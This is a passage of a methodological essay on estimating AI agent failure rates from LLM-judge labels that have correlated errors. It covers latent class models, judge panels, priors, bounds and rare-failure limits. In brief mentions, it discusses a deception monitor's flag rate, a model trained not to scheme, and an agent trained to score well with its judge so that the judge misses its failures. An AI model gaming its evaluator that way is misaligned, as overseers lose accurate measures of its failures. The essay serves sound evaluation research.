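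The reason is visible in the covariance between two labels on the same run. Under conditional independence it is

m₂ − m₁² = θ(1 − θ)J².

The model assumes that repeated labels agree beyond chance only because the judge recognises the truth, so repeated mistakes look like accuracy. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, notes that positively correlated errors would make the analysis overestimate sensitivity and specificity. The study found no convincing evidence of such correlation between laboratory methods, so assuming independent errors may sometimes be reasonable. But when that assumption fails, the estimates for three tests "clearly have no basis", according to *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007).

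### Ten labels worth less than two

Zhang and Martinez tested the assumption on 52,500 judgments. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judged whether each of 250 answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model labelled each answer ten times under each of three prompts: the benchmark's own prompt, a version that also asked how difficult the case was, and one without the reference answer. A balanced set, in which half the answers are correct, supplied 150 of the answers, and a harder set, in which most are wrong, supplied the other 100. Human labels were available for comparison, but the latent class models did not use them.

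To see what correlated labels are worth, take runs with the same true status. Let v be the variance of a single label and ρ the correlation between two labels on the same run. The average of N labels has variance

[Nv + N(N − 1)ρv]/N² = (v/N) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Independent labels would give v/N. The N labels are therefore worth only

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is the effective number of labels.

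On the balanced set, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten labels were worth between 1.81 and 1.07 independent ones. More labels would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. For the most correlated model under the benchmark's own prompt, going from ten labels to twenty would raise it from 1.116 to 1.123. Zhang and Martinez also tried to explain the correlation by the difficulty the models reported for each case, but this removed at most 35% of the excess variation.

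They then fitted the binomial mixture in 42 settings (seven models, three prompts and two sets of answers). Its 95% interval for the miss rate, 1 − s, never contained the value calculated from the human labels. The mixture also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every setting, typically by 31 percentage points. For most answers, nearly all ten labels were the same, and the mixture can fit such consistency only with error rates close to zero.

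### Allowing for correlated labels

Zhang and Martinez's remedy is a beta-binomial model. It gives each failure its own chance of a failure label, drawn from a beta distribution with mean s, instead of giving every failure the same chance s. It does the same for non-failures, with mean f. Some failures can then be easy to spot while others are nearly always missed. One extra parameter, ρ, sets how much the chances vary, and ρ = 0 gives the binomial model again.

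The extra unknown requires more labels. Four labels per run give four free proportions for four unknowns, but some sets of counts still have two solutions. In one of Zhang and Martinez's examples, an agent that fails 50% of the time and one that fails 75% of the time produce exactly the same distribution of counts:

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 50% | 75% |
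| Sensitivity | 85% | 62% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Five labels are enough for almost all parameter values, provided ρ is below 1 and J is positive.

On the balanced set, the new model's 95% intervals contained the human-based failure rate in 19 of 21 settings, the miss rate in 19 and the false-positive rate in all 21. On the harder set, the figures were 19, 12 and 14. Most of the coverage failures there came from seven settings without a reference answer, where the judges accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, making J negative. The new model's better coverage came with much wider intervals, averaging 53 points for the miss rate on the balanced set, compared with 4 for the binomial model.

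The intervals performed worse in simulations with high correlation. With ten labels per run, the interval for the sum of the two error rates contained the true value 56% of the time at ρ = 0.75 and 36% at ρ = 0.90. These intervals used a cruder approximation than the benchmark intervals, but high correlations also occurred on the benchmark, where six of the seven judges were above 0.70 under the benchmark's own prompt.

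Repeated labels also have a more basic limit. They can reveal a group of runs that the judge model always flags, but no number of them can show whether those runs are obvious failures or successes that the judge always mislabels. The beta-binomial model produces an estimate by assuming that the chances of being flagged follow a beta distribution. If they follow a different distribution, the labels alone do little to prevent a wrong estimate.

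### What a few checked cases add

Checking some cases shows directly which of them are failures, so the estimate no longer depends on assuming that J is positive, and two labels per run are enough. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true status of 10% of the answers, the average error in the estimated failure rate fell from 12.2 points to 2.7 in settings with a positive J, and from 27.3 points to 4.0 in the others.

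These gains are too optimistic, as Zhang and Martinez acknowledge. They drew the checked cases in proportion to the numbers of right and wrong answers, so the failure rate among the checked cases nearly matched the rate they were estimating. An evaluator who doesn't know the answers can't do that. Their simulation with 50 random checks among 500 cases, each with ten labels and a correlation of 0.5, is a fairer test. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of the estimated failure rate, in percentage points.

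| Method | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 | J = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labels, no checks | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| 50 checks, no labels | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary PPI, with majority labels | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| Beta-binomial model with labels and checks | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Fifty checks alone gave better estimates than 5,000 labels alone, even with the good judge. Combining the two improved the estimates further when the judge was good, but made almost no difference when the judge was poor. The simulation also favoured the beta-binomial model because it generated the data from that model. Zhang and Martinez recommend methods such as PPI when a random sample of checks is available and the evaluator only needs a rate.

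Checking other runs doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular run failed. If the judge model flags failures and non-failures at about the same rate, a run's labels contain little information about whether it failed, even if we know the judge's exact error rates.

### Panels of different judges

An evaluator could replace the ten readings by one model with single readings by several different models, hoping that the models will mislabel different transcripts. This works only if the models' errors are nearly independent, and most of the evidence so far suggests they are not.

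*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people was taken as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates.

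Some of these errors may be disputes about the definition, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the nine votes also provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Newer and more accurate judges still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while a majority vote of three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would have been right about 98% of the time.

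Using models from different companies made little difference to the average error correlation, which was 0.42 for judges from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Mixing strong models with weaker open-weight ones reduced the correlation, and eleven such judges were equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5%, because the extra judges made more mistakes. The effective number of votes measures how much the votes overlap but not how accurate they are.

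#### What a majority or a unanimous vote is worth

When judges make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be worse than the best single judge. Kohli's panel was 6.5 points behind its best member on one dataset, 2.5 points behind on another, and about level on the third. The same happens when models answer questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An evaluator who wants to use only the best judge still needs checked answers to find out which judge that is.

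Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. If their errors had been independent, 99.99% would have been correct. Shared errors make unanimous failure labels even less reliable when failures are rare. Suppose the company uses three judges, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 3%. If their errors were independent, a run that all three flagged would be a failure 99.8% of the time. If all three wrongly flag the same 1% of successful runs, they will unanimously flag about 19 successes and 27 failures, so a unanimous failure label will be right only about 58% of the time.

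Measures of disagreement can't detect mistakes that all the judges share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a common measure of how divided a panel is, is zero whether all the judges are right or all are wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges did little better than guessing on outputs that a fifth judge had flagged, which is what shared mistakes would produce.

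Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad responses on samples of 100 pairs, with ten votes on each pair. A test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes have not helped much. Kohli found that the Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

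### Different models that fit equally well

A latent class model can allow for shared errors, as the beta-binomial model does for repeated labels. For panels, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) adds terms for the dependence between judges. The analyst then has to choose a form for the dependence, and the labels may not be enough to determine which form is correct.

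Albert and Dodd (2004) made this objection about medical tests in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. They showed that the estimated error rates are sensitive to the assumed dependence, and that it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which model is right. The judge model whose errors half repeat is a simple example. Its labels could come from independent errors and a failure rate of 3.8%, or from repeated errors and a failure rate of 2.6%. Both explanations predict exactly the same counts for three labels per run, so even a million runs could not show which is right.

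Even with several judges, it is hard to tell how their errors depend on each other. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests it is typically very difficult to distinguish the usual forms of dependence, although the estimates differ substantially depending on which form is assumed. Tests of model fit do not reliably detect a wrong choice, as van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that if an analyst assumes nothing about how the errors depend on each other, the Dawid–Skene approach no longer gives a single estimate.

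It is better to choose adjudicators that have little reason to err on the same cases, such as a judge model that reads transcripts and a script that looks for the order in the supplier's records. This makes independence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because both could still fail on an ambiguous task.

Albert and Dodd later found that knowing the true status of even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence, according to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health. Checking a small percentage may still take a lot of reading when failures are rare. If the company checked a random 5% of its 2,000 runs, it would expect to find only two or three failures, too few to show whether its judges miss the same failures each time.

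## Assumed error rates: priors and bounds

With only two or three checked failures, an evaluator can't measure a judge model's sensitivity and has to rely partly on an assumption. The assumption can be a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of s and f, or a range that the evaluator is prepared to defend. Either will always produce a failure rate, so the hard part is justifying the assumption.

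### A prior for each unknown

The Bayesian version of the Rogan–Gladen correction treats θ, s and f as unknown. Let X be the number of failure labels among n runs, a the number of failures the judge model caught among m₁ checked failures, and b the number of false alarms among m₀ checked non-failures. Then

X ~ Binomial(n, f + Jθ)

a ~ Binomial(m₁, s)

b ~ Binomial(m₀, f),

where ~ means "follows the distribution", and θ, s and f each have a prior. Multiplying the three binomial probabilities by the priors and rescaling the result gives the posterior, which expresses what the evaluator should believe after seeing the counts.

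Suppose the company uses flat priors and its archive, where the judge model caught 80 of 100 failures and wrongly flagged 12 of 400 non-failures. Based on the archive alone, there is a 95% probability that f is between about 1.7% and 5.2%. The Bayesian model then in effect repeats the Rogan–Gladen calculation for every plausible combination of p, s and f, and drops the combinations that would make θ negative. The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.3% to 4.8%, with a median of 2.5%. The Lang–Reiczigel interval for the same data was 0% to 5.0%, so with 500 checked cases the choice of method hardly matters.

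The prior matters when the checks are missing. Suppose the company knows that s is 0.80 but has not checked any non-failures, and its engineers believe that f is between 1% and 4%, with all values equally likely. With 2,000 labels and a label rate of 5%, the 95% interval for θ is about 0.9% to 5.5%. With two million labels and the same label rate, it is about 1.4% to 5.0%, and more labels would not narrow it. The labels would also barely change the engineers' beliefs about f, because every value from 1% to 4% can produce a label rate of 5%.

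A colleague who believes that f is between 3% and 6% would learn slightly more from the same labels. The labels rule out any f above 5%, since false alarms alone would then produce more failure labels than the judge gave. But the colleague would conclude that the agent fails less than 2.6% of the time, which the engineers would dispute. Collecting more labels from the judge would not settle the disagreement, but a few hundred checked non-failures could.

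The prior on θ also matters. Zhang and Martinez give the log-odds of the true rate a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, which puts 95% of the probability on rates between 5% and 95%. That was sensible for their benchmark, where at least half of the answers were wrong. For the company's agent, the same prior would make a failure rate near 5% about three times as probable as one near 1% before anyone had looked at a run.

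### The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, a research team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That estimate was 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases, and implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected.

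In earlier trials, the test had been negative for 399 of 401 people known not to have antibodies and positive for 103 of 122 people known to have them. The false-positive rate therefore seemed to be about 0.5%, which would explain about 17 of the 50 positives. But a rate of 1.5% would explain all 50, and a test with that rate would still give two or fewer false positives among 401 people without antibodies about 6% of the time.

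Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, fitted the model above to these counts with flat priors and got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8% for the infection rate. This differs from the team's interval partly because Gelman and Carpenter did not have the raw data they needed to repeat the population adjustment. The lower limit is zero because the test's specificity is uncertain. They concluded that the data were consistent with the team's claims, but also with almost nobody in the county having been infected.

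The company is in nearly the same position, because its label rate is not far above the judge model's false-positive rate. Even when specificity is as high as 99.5%, an error of one percentage point in it could account for the whole estimate for a disease that affects one person in a hundred, though it would barely matter for one that affects a third of the population.

#### When the error rates vary between laboratories

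The Santa Clara team later gathered 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity, and pooled them as if every laboratory had the same error rates. The studies disagreed with each other too much for that to be true. Gelman and Carpenter instead gave each study its own rates and assumed that the log-odds of those rates followed a normal distribution. For specificity in study j,

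log[(1 − fⱼ)/fⱼ] ~ Normal(μ, σ²),

and similarly for sensitivity. The standard deviation σ measures how much the laboratories differ, and the data have to estimate it along with everything else.

With weak priors on σ, the variation between studies, for both specificity and sensitivity, the interval for the infection rate was 0% to 16%, although only 1.5% of the sample had tested positive. Three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies, so the model allowed for the possibility that the test had detected as few as 7% of infections in Santa Clara. Gelman and Carpenter did not believe this, so they replaced both priors with stronger ones, under which a new laboratory's sensitivity would probably be between 78% and 87%. The interval narrowed to 0.1% to 2.1%.

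The median was 1.6% both times, so the priors changed the uncertainty far more than the estimate. Across a wide range of priors, the upper limit depended heavily on how much sensitivity was allowed to vary. The lower limit was fairly stable unless specificity was forced to be almost the same everywhere. An evaluator could therefore rely on such an analysis more to avoid overstating an agent's failure rate than to avoid understating it.

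An earlier post by Gelman, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), gave an interval of 0.3% to 2.4% for the infection rate, compared with 0.7% to 1.8% in the Stanford team's analysis. It attributed most of the extra width to possible differences between laboratories.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling gives each laboratory its own error rates but uses the other laboratories' data to help estimate them. It is a compromise between using the same rates for every laboratory and estimating each laboratory's rates only from its own checks.

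Suppose the judge model's false-positive rate averages 3% across many kinds of task, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points between them. This prior carries about as much information as 100 checked non-failures with three false alarms. If experts check 20 successful travel bookings and find that the judge wrongly flagged two, the rate from those checks alone is 10%, but the partially pooled estimate is (3 + 2)/(100 + 20), or 4.2%. If the judge had wrongly flagged 40 of 400, the same 10%, the pooled estimate would be (3 + 40)/(100 + 400), or 8.6%. The estimate moves further from the average and closer to the group's own rate as experts check more of that group's cases.

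By the same arithmetic, if false-positive rates vary this much between agents, checked runs from older agents, however many there are, provide no more information about a new agent's rate than checking about 100 of its own successful runs would. The company's interval of 0.3% to 4.8% assumed that f had not changed. Allowing for this much variation would widen it to between nearly zero and about 6%.

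Partial pooling assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance sets any of them apart. Different kinds of errand may meet this condition, but a new agent trained to score well with the judge model does not, because its training is a specific reason to expect the judge to miss more of its failures. Such an agent needs its own checks or a prior that allows for the difference.

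Pooling also requires enough groups to estimate how much their error rates vary. On the biology questions that Fiedler used, Mistral Large rejected 1% of one model's right answers and 25% of the other's. If the spread between these two rates were the true spread across models, a third model's rate would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside 0.5% to 41%.

#### Models of automated graders

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies partial pooling to automated graders. In its running example, a researcher and a judge model score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. A regression estimates how lenient each grader is, how good each tested model is, and whether particular graders favour particular models. When there are several people and several judge models, the regression treats each grader's leniency as drawn from a distribution for its type (human or model), so the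 estimates for graders with few scores also use information from the others.

All of the data are simulated, so the paper demonstrates a method but provides no evidence about real judges. The pooled model predicted the simulated scores no better than a model without pooling. Dubois and colleagues expected this because they had not built group differences into the data. When two models predict equally well, they advise choosing the simpler one unless there is a theoretical reason to use the more complex one.

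These regressions estimate shifts in scores, not s and f. An evaluator with yes-or-no labels could get both error rates by adding the true status of checked runs. For judge j and run i, with Yᵢ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

log-odds of a failure label = αⱼ + βⱼYᵢ.

The false-positive rate depends on αⱼ alone, and the sensitivity depends on αⱼ + βⱼ. A stricter judge has a higher α, which raises both rates. For the company's judge model, adding 0.5 to α would raise the false-positive rate from 3% to about 5% and the sensitivity from 80% to about 87%. A judge that is better at telling failures from non-failures has a higher β. Both α and β can vary by judge, task or tested model, with partial pooling.

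In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at AISI introduced software for fitting such models to evaluations with nested data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that these models gave less biased results on question-answering benchmarks than methods that ignored the nesting, and the most stable results on an agentic benchmark. A model that pools labels still needs checked cases or assumptions about the errors to show which labels are wrong.

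### Ranges instead of priors

Some readers will accept that f is between 1% and 4% but not that every value in between is equally probable. They can still get a range for θ. Differentiating θ = (p − f)/(s − f) gives

∂θ/∂s = −θ/J and ∂θ/∂f = −(1 − θ)/J.

If p is between f and s, θ falls as either s or f rises. When s is higher, the judge catches a larger share of failures, so fewer failures are enough to produce the same number of labels. A higher f means that more of those labels are false alarms and fewer come from real failures. The highest possible θ therefore comes from the lowest s and f, and the lowest θ from the highest s and f.

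If p is 5%, s is between 0.60 and 0.95, and f is between 0.01 and 0.04, then θ is at least

(0.05 − 0.04)/(0.95 − 0.04) ≈ 1.1%

and at most

(0.05 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01) ≈ 6.8%.

| Assumption about the judge model | Possible failure rates |
|---|---|
| s = 1 and f = 0 | 5.0% |
| f = 0.03, s between 0.60 and 0.95 | 2.2% to 3.5% |
| s = 0.80, f between 0.01 and 0.04 | 1.3% to 5.1% |
| s between 0.60 and 0.95, f between 0.01 and 0.04 | 1.1% to 6.8% |
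| s at least 0.60, f at most 0.04 | 1.0% to 8.3% |
| J is positive | 0% to 100% |

A wide range for s widens the bounds on the true failure rate less than a narrow range for f does, as the second and third rows show. The last row includes extreme cases, such as an agent that always fails paired with a judge that catches only 5% of its failures.

These ranges treat p as known. To account for sampling error in the 2,000 labels, the company can replace 5% with the ends of the Wilson interval for p, 4.1% and 6.0%. The range in the fourth row then becomes 0.1% to 8.5%.

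The fifth row uses a result from *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, which requires only an assumed minimum sensitivity and minimum specificity. The paper proves that for yes-or-no labels, no narrower range follows from these two assumptions. The result also applies to panels of judges, however strongly their errors are correlated. The evaluator chooses a rule, such as counting a run as flagged if all three judges flag it, and sets limits on that rule's error rates. Keeping track of which judge gave which label can narrow the range. In an example with three models labelling toxic comments, using separate accuracy limits for each model made the range about half as wide as using only the number of votes.

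An evaluator can also set limits on precision. If at least 30% of flagged runs are real failures, θ is at least 0.30 × 5%, or 1.5%. If at most 2% of unflagged runs are failures, θ is at most 5% + 0.02 × 95%, or 6.9%. But precision changes with the failure rate, so the evaluator can't simply borrow these limits from another agent.

#### Bounds on infection rates

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used bounds of this kind early in the pandemic. They assumed that every positive swab test was correct and that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. They also assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since doctors mostly tested people with symptoms.

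| Place, up to 6 April 2020 | Share of people tested | Possible infection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% |
| New York | 1.7% | 0.8% to 64.5% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 0.3% to 51.0% |

Nearly all of the width of the bounds comes from people who were not tested. The company's judge model labelled every run, so the only remaining uncertainty is about the judge's accuracy. Assuming no false positives is also less plausible for the company than it was for swab tests of people with symptoms, because more than half of the judge's failure labels are false alarms.

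These ranges are wide, but they still rule out some rates. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died. Manski and Molinari's upper limit for the death rate among everyone infected was 8.6%, so 12.5% was too high an estimate of that rate under any infection rate they allowed. The company's range of 1.1% to 6.8% likewise rules out a failure rate of 10%, but it can't show whether the agent fails less often than a rival with a 3% failure rate.

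Manski and Molinari call it misguided to report a single estimate that rests on poorly justified assumptions. A range has the same weakness if nobody can justify its ends. For example, if f is assumed to be at most 4% but is actually 4.5%, the failure rate could be as low as 0.6%, well below the lower limit calculated from the 4% bound.

#### Limits within a likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses the joint likelihood for checked and unchecked runs but restricts the error rates s and f to an interval each. Each interval is the central 75% of that rate's posterior, computed from the checked runs with a flat prior. The intervals narrow as more runs are checked.

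A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, and at least one of two independent intervals does so about 44% of the time. The paper's method allows the resulting bias in exchange for lower variance. On the paper's simulated and real evaluations, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not divide the runs into groups. A version with separate error rates for runs grouped by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The method is reasonable for someone who wants the best single estimate, but not for someone who needs a reliable interval.

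### What justifies an error model

The best source for an assumed error rate is a count of checked cases that others can inspect. A critic can examine "specificity is 97%, from 388 of 400 successful runs that two experts read", but not "our judge is about 97% accurate". The count applies only to one judge model with one set of instructions. If the company changes either, it can run the new version on the same cases without asking the experts to reread them, as Fiedler notes.

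The checked cases also have to resemble the runs under evaluation. The protocol in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) corrects the label rate only where the checked cases cover the new runs and the judge can tell failures from non-failures, and otherwise reports a range. This is a sensible default, and an evaluator who departs from it should explain why the checked cases are still relevant.

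#### Implications that the labels can refute

Labels can rule out an assumed error model but can't confirm it. If J is positive, the model implies a label rate between the false-positive rate f and the sensitivity s, so a rate outside those limits contradicts it. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, such a contradiction produces an empty range of failure rates, because none fits both the labels and the assumed accuracy.

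This test can catch the common shortcut of assuming that a judge is equally good at recognising failures and non-failures. One of the models in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) makes this assumption by giving each judge a single accuracy. On the company's archive, the judge model labelled 468 of 500 runs correctly, or 93.6%. If it were that accurate on both failures and non-failures, it would wrongly flag 6.4% of the non-failures, and the label rate could not be as low as 5%. The judge is more accurate than that on non-failures and less accurate on failures.

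The company can apply the test to each kind of errand separately. Suppose the judge flags 5 of 500 grocery orders. A false-positive rate of 3% would produce at least 15 flags on average, and 5 or fewer would occur only about 0.3% of the time. So 3% is too high for grocery orders, even if it is right as an average across all errands. An assumed rate that passes the test may still be wrong, because a rate of 0% always passes.

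#### Predicting new checked cases

A stronger test is to fix the error rates first, then compare their predictions with checked cases that weren't used to choose them. If the archive's sensitivity of 80% and false-positive rate f of 3% hold in the company's later random sample, the judge should catch about 13 of the 16 failures and wrongly flag about 15 of the 484 non-failures. It caught 13 and wrongly flagged 17, so the rates passed. The test is informative about f but less so about sensitivity, since catching 13 of 16 failures is consistent with any sensitivity from about 57% to 93%.

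Dubois and colleagues compare statistical models by how well they predict scores left out of the fitting. This is a good way to decide whether graders differ, but it can't distinguish between error models that imply the same label rate, because those models predict future labels equally well. Zhang and Martinez instead measured how far off the binomial latent class model's error rates were by comparing them with human labels.

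#### Rival models

If several error models pass these tests, the evaluator should report the conclusion under each. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) does this for a medical AI system, examining whether its results stay stable under other defensible assumptions about the reference labels.

The company could compare three cases. If the archive's error rates still hold, the failure rate is 2.6%. If the new agent's failures are subtler and s has fallen to 0.60, the rate is 3.5%. If the judge has become stricter and f has risen to 4.5%, the rate is 0.7%. All three estimates are below 5%, but only the first two are above 1%.

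Agreement among rival models adds support for an estimate only if the models are realistic. Manski and Molinari complain that researchers often try several strong assumptions without good reason to believe any of them.

### Do priors smuggle in the answer?

In the Santa Clara analysis, stronger priors on how much the test's error rates vary cut the upper limit on prevalence from 16% to 2.1%. A sceptic can argue that a result this sensitive to the priors seems to reflect the analyst's beliefs rather than the prevalence of the disease, and that counting labels at least gives everyone the same answer.

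Analysts who count labels all get the same answer because they all use the same prior. Reporting 5% as the failure rate assumes with complete certainty that s = 1 and f = 0. This is a much stronger assumption than any of the priors above, and checked cases have already shown it to be false. Gelman and Carpenter answer the Santa Clara objection in the same way, writing that avoiding the prior would only "sweep it under the rug". The Santa Clara team's pooled analysis also depended on an assumption about variation, namely that the test's accuracy did not vary between laboratories.

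Other statistical methods have the same problem. Gelman and Carpenter cite a non-Bayesian analysis by William Fithian, which found that the data could not rule out an infection rate of zero once specificity could vary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for small evaluations, mostly uses non-Bayesian methods. But it says this choice matters much less than correcting judge scores before running statistics on them, which is not usually done.

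This reply shows that the uncorrected rate is a poor default, but not that any particular prior is right, and the sceptic is correct that priors are easy to abuse. A company that wanted its agent to look good could assume that f is about 4.5% and report a failure rate of 0.7%, and its 2,000 labels would be consistent with that assumption. Writing down the priors before anyone sees the label rate makes such abuse harder. Publishing the three sets of counts also helps, because a reader who disagrees with the prior on f can then replace it and recalculate.

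## Rare failures and tests against a limit

Suppose the company improves its agent until it really fails in only one run in a thousand. The judge model still flags 3% of successful runs, so the label rate falls only to about 3.1%, and almost all of the flagged runs are false alarms.

### The false-positive floor

An agent that never fails still has a label rate of f. Further improvements to a good agent therefore barely change its labels. With s = 0.80 and f = 0.03:

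| True failure rate | Label rate | Share of failure labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.77% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 3.08% | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 3.01% | 0.3% |
| 0% | 3.00% | 0% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, experts would have to read about 38 flagged transcripts to find one real failure. The label rate is only 0.08 percentage points higher than for an agent that never fails. Even if the company knew f exactly, it would need about 190,000 labelled runs to get a 95% margin of 0.08 points. Its estimate of f, from 400 checked non-failures, has a margin of about 1.7 points, more than twenty times the difference it needs to detect.

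Companies run into this floor in practice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators at MagicSchool, an educational AI company. Once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produced far more false flags than real ones, and more than the analysts could handle. One remedy was a panel of judges that stops at the first passing verdict, so that a case is flagged only if every judge fails it. This lowers f at little extra expense, but it also lowers s, because one lenient judge can let a real failure through.

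Published safety figures can also be close to the rate that false positives alone would produce. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's o1 system card, in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to about 100,000 prompts. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.17% would produce the same figure if none of the responses were deceptive.

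### No labelled failures

Some adjudicators have almost no false alarms. Suppose the company replaces its judge model with a script that looks for each order in the supplier's records, and the script flags none of 3,000 runs. If the label rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, so the 95% upper bound on the label rate is about 0.10%. Statisticians call this approximation, 3/n for n runs with no flags, the rule of three.

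The bound on the true failure rate is higher, because the script may miss failures. The label rate includes every failure that the script catches, so p ≥ sθ and therefore

θ ≤ p/s.

Suppose the company also runs the script on ten known failures and it catches all ten. To be 95% confident in both bounds together, we can allow each a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The upper bound on p is then 3.69/3,000, or 0.123%. The lower bound on s solves s^10 = 0.025, which gives 69%. Dividing the bound on p by the bound on s gives an upper bound on θ of about 0.18%.

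| Known failures caught | Lower bound on s | Upper bound on θ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% | 0.42% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% | 0.28% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 0.18% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% | 0.13% |

Once ten out of ten known failures have been caught, adding runs lowers the bound more than testing more known failures. Tripling the runs to 9,000 would lower the bound to 0.06% if there were still no flags.

If the adjudicator hasn't been tested on known failures, a count of zero gives no useful bound on θ, because a broken script that never flags anything would produce the same result. Reichherzer and colleagues mention an evaluation that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini trained not to scheme. By the rule of three, the label rate is at most about 0.11%. If the adjudicator caught only half of the real cases, the bound on the true rate would be twice that.

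### Planted and collected failures

The 0.18% bound assumes that the script catches unseen failures as often as it caught the known ones. An evaluator can collect known failures from older agents or plant them, for example by deleting an order from a copy of the supplier's records. Either kind may be easier to catch than unseen failures, because somebody already noticed the collected ones, and whoever plants a failure usually knows what it looks like.

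MagicSchool kept a pool of egregious failures and used it to check that its evaluators had not become too lenient. This is a sensible way to detect a judge that has stopped working, but the catch rate on egregious failures probably overstates the catch rate on ordinary ones.

The difference could be large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concerns a production judge that, as its title indicates, missed most failures in agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. It separates failures visible within a single turn from those that depend on earlier turns. Planted single-turn errors would not measure how often a judge misses the second kind. If s is really 20%, no flags in 3,000 runs means only that θ is below about 0.5%.

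Planting failures can also distort the estimate of f, because answers without the planted error may contain other errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) induced a false claim in a system that answers questions from documents, then compared answers that adopted the claim with answers that avoided it. Judges flagged some of the answers that seemed to avoid it, which looked like false alarms. When people reviewed 25 of these, 22 contained some other error, two had adopted the claim and one was unclear. Treating every answer without the planted error as correct would therefore have overestimated f.

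Known failures should go through the whole evaluation pipeline, because a good judge's verdict can still get lost. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), an annotator checked 300 generated texts and found that the judge had missed no sensitive diagnosis. But API failures had duplicated some records, and 29 patients had a negative label even though the judge had cited evidence of their diagnosis. On review, the researchers changed 24 of those labels to positive.

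### A limit on the label rate

Often the company needs a decision more than an estimate. A customer might require a failure rate below 5%. Feng and colleagues frame this as a statistical test of the hypothesis that θ is at least some limit α. The agent passes only if the labels make that hypothesis implausible.

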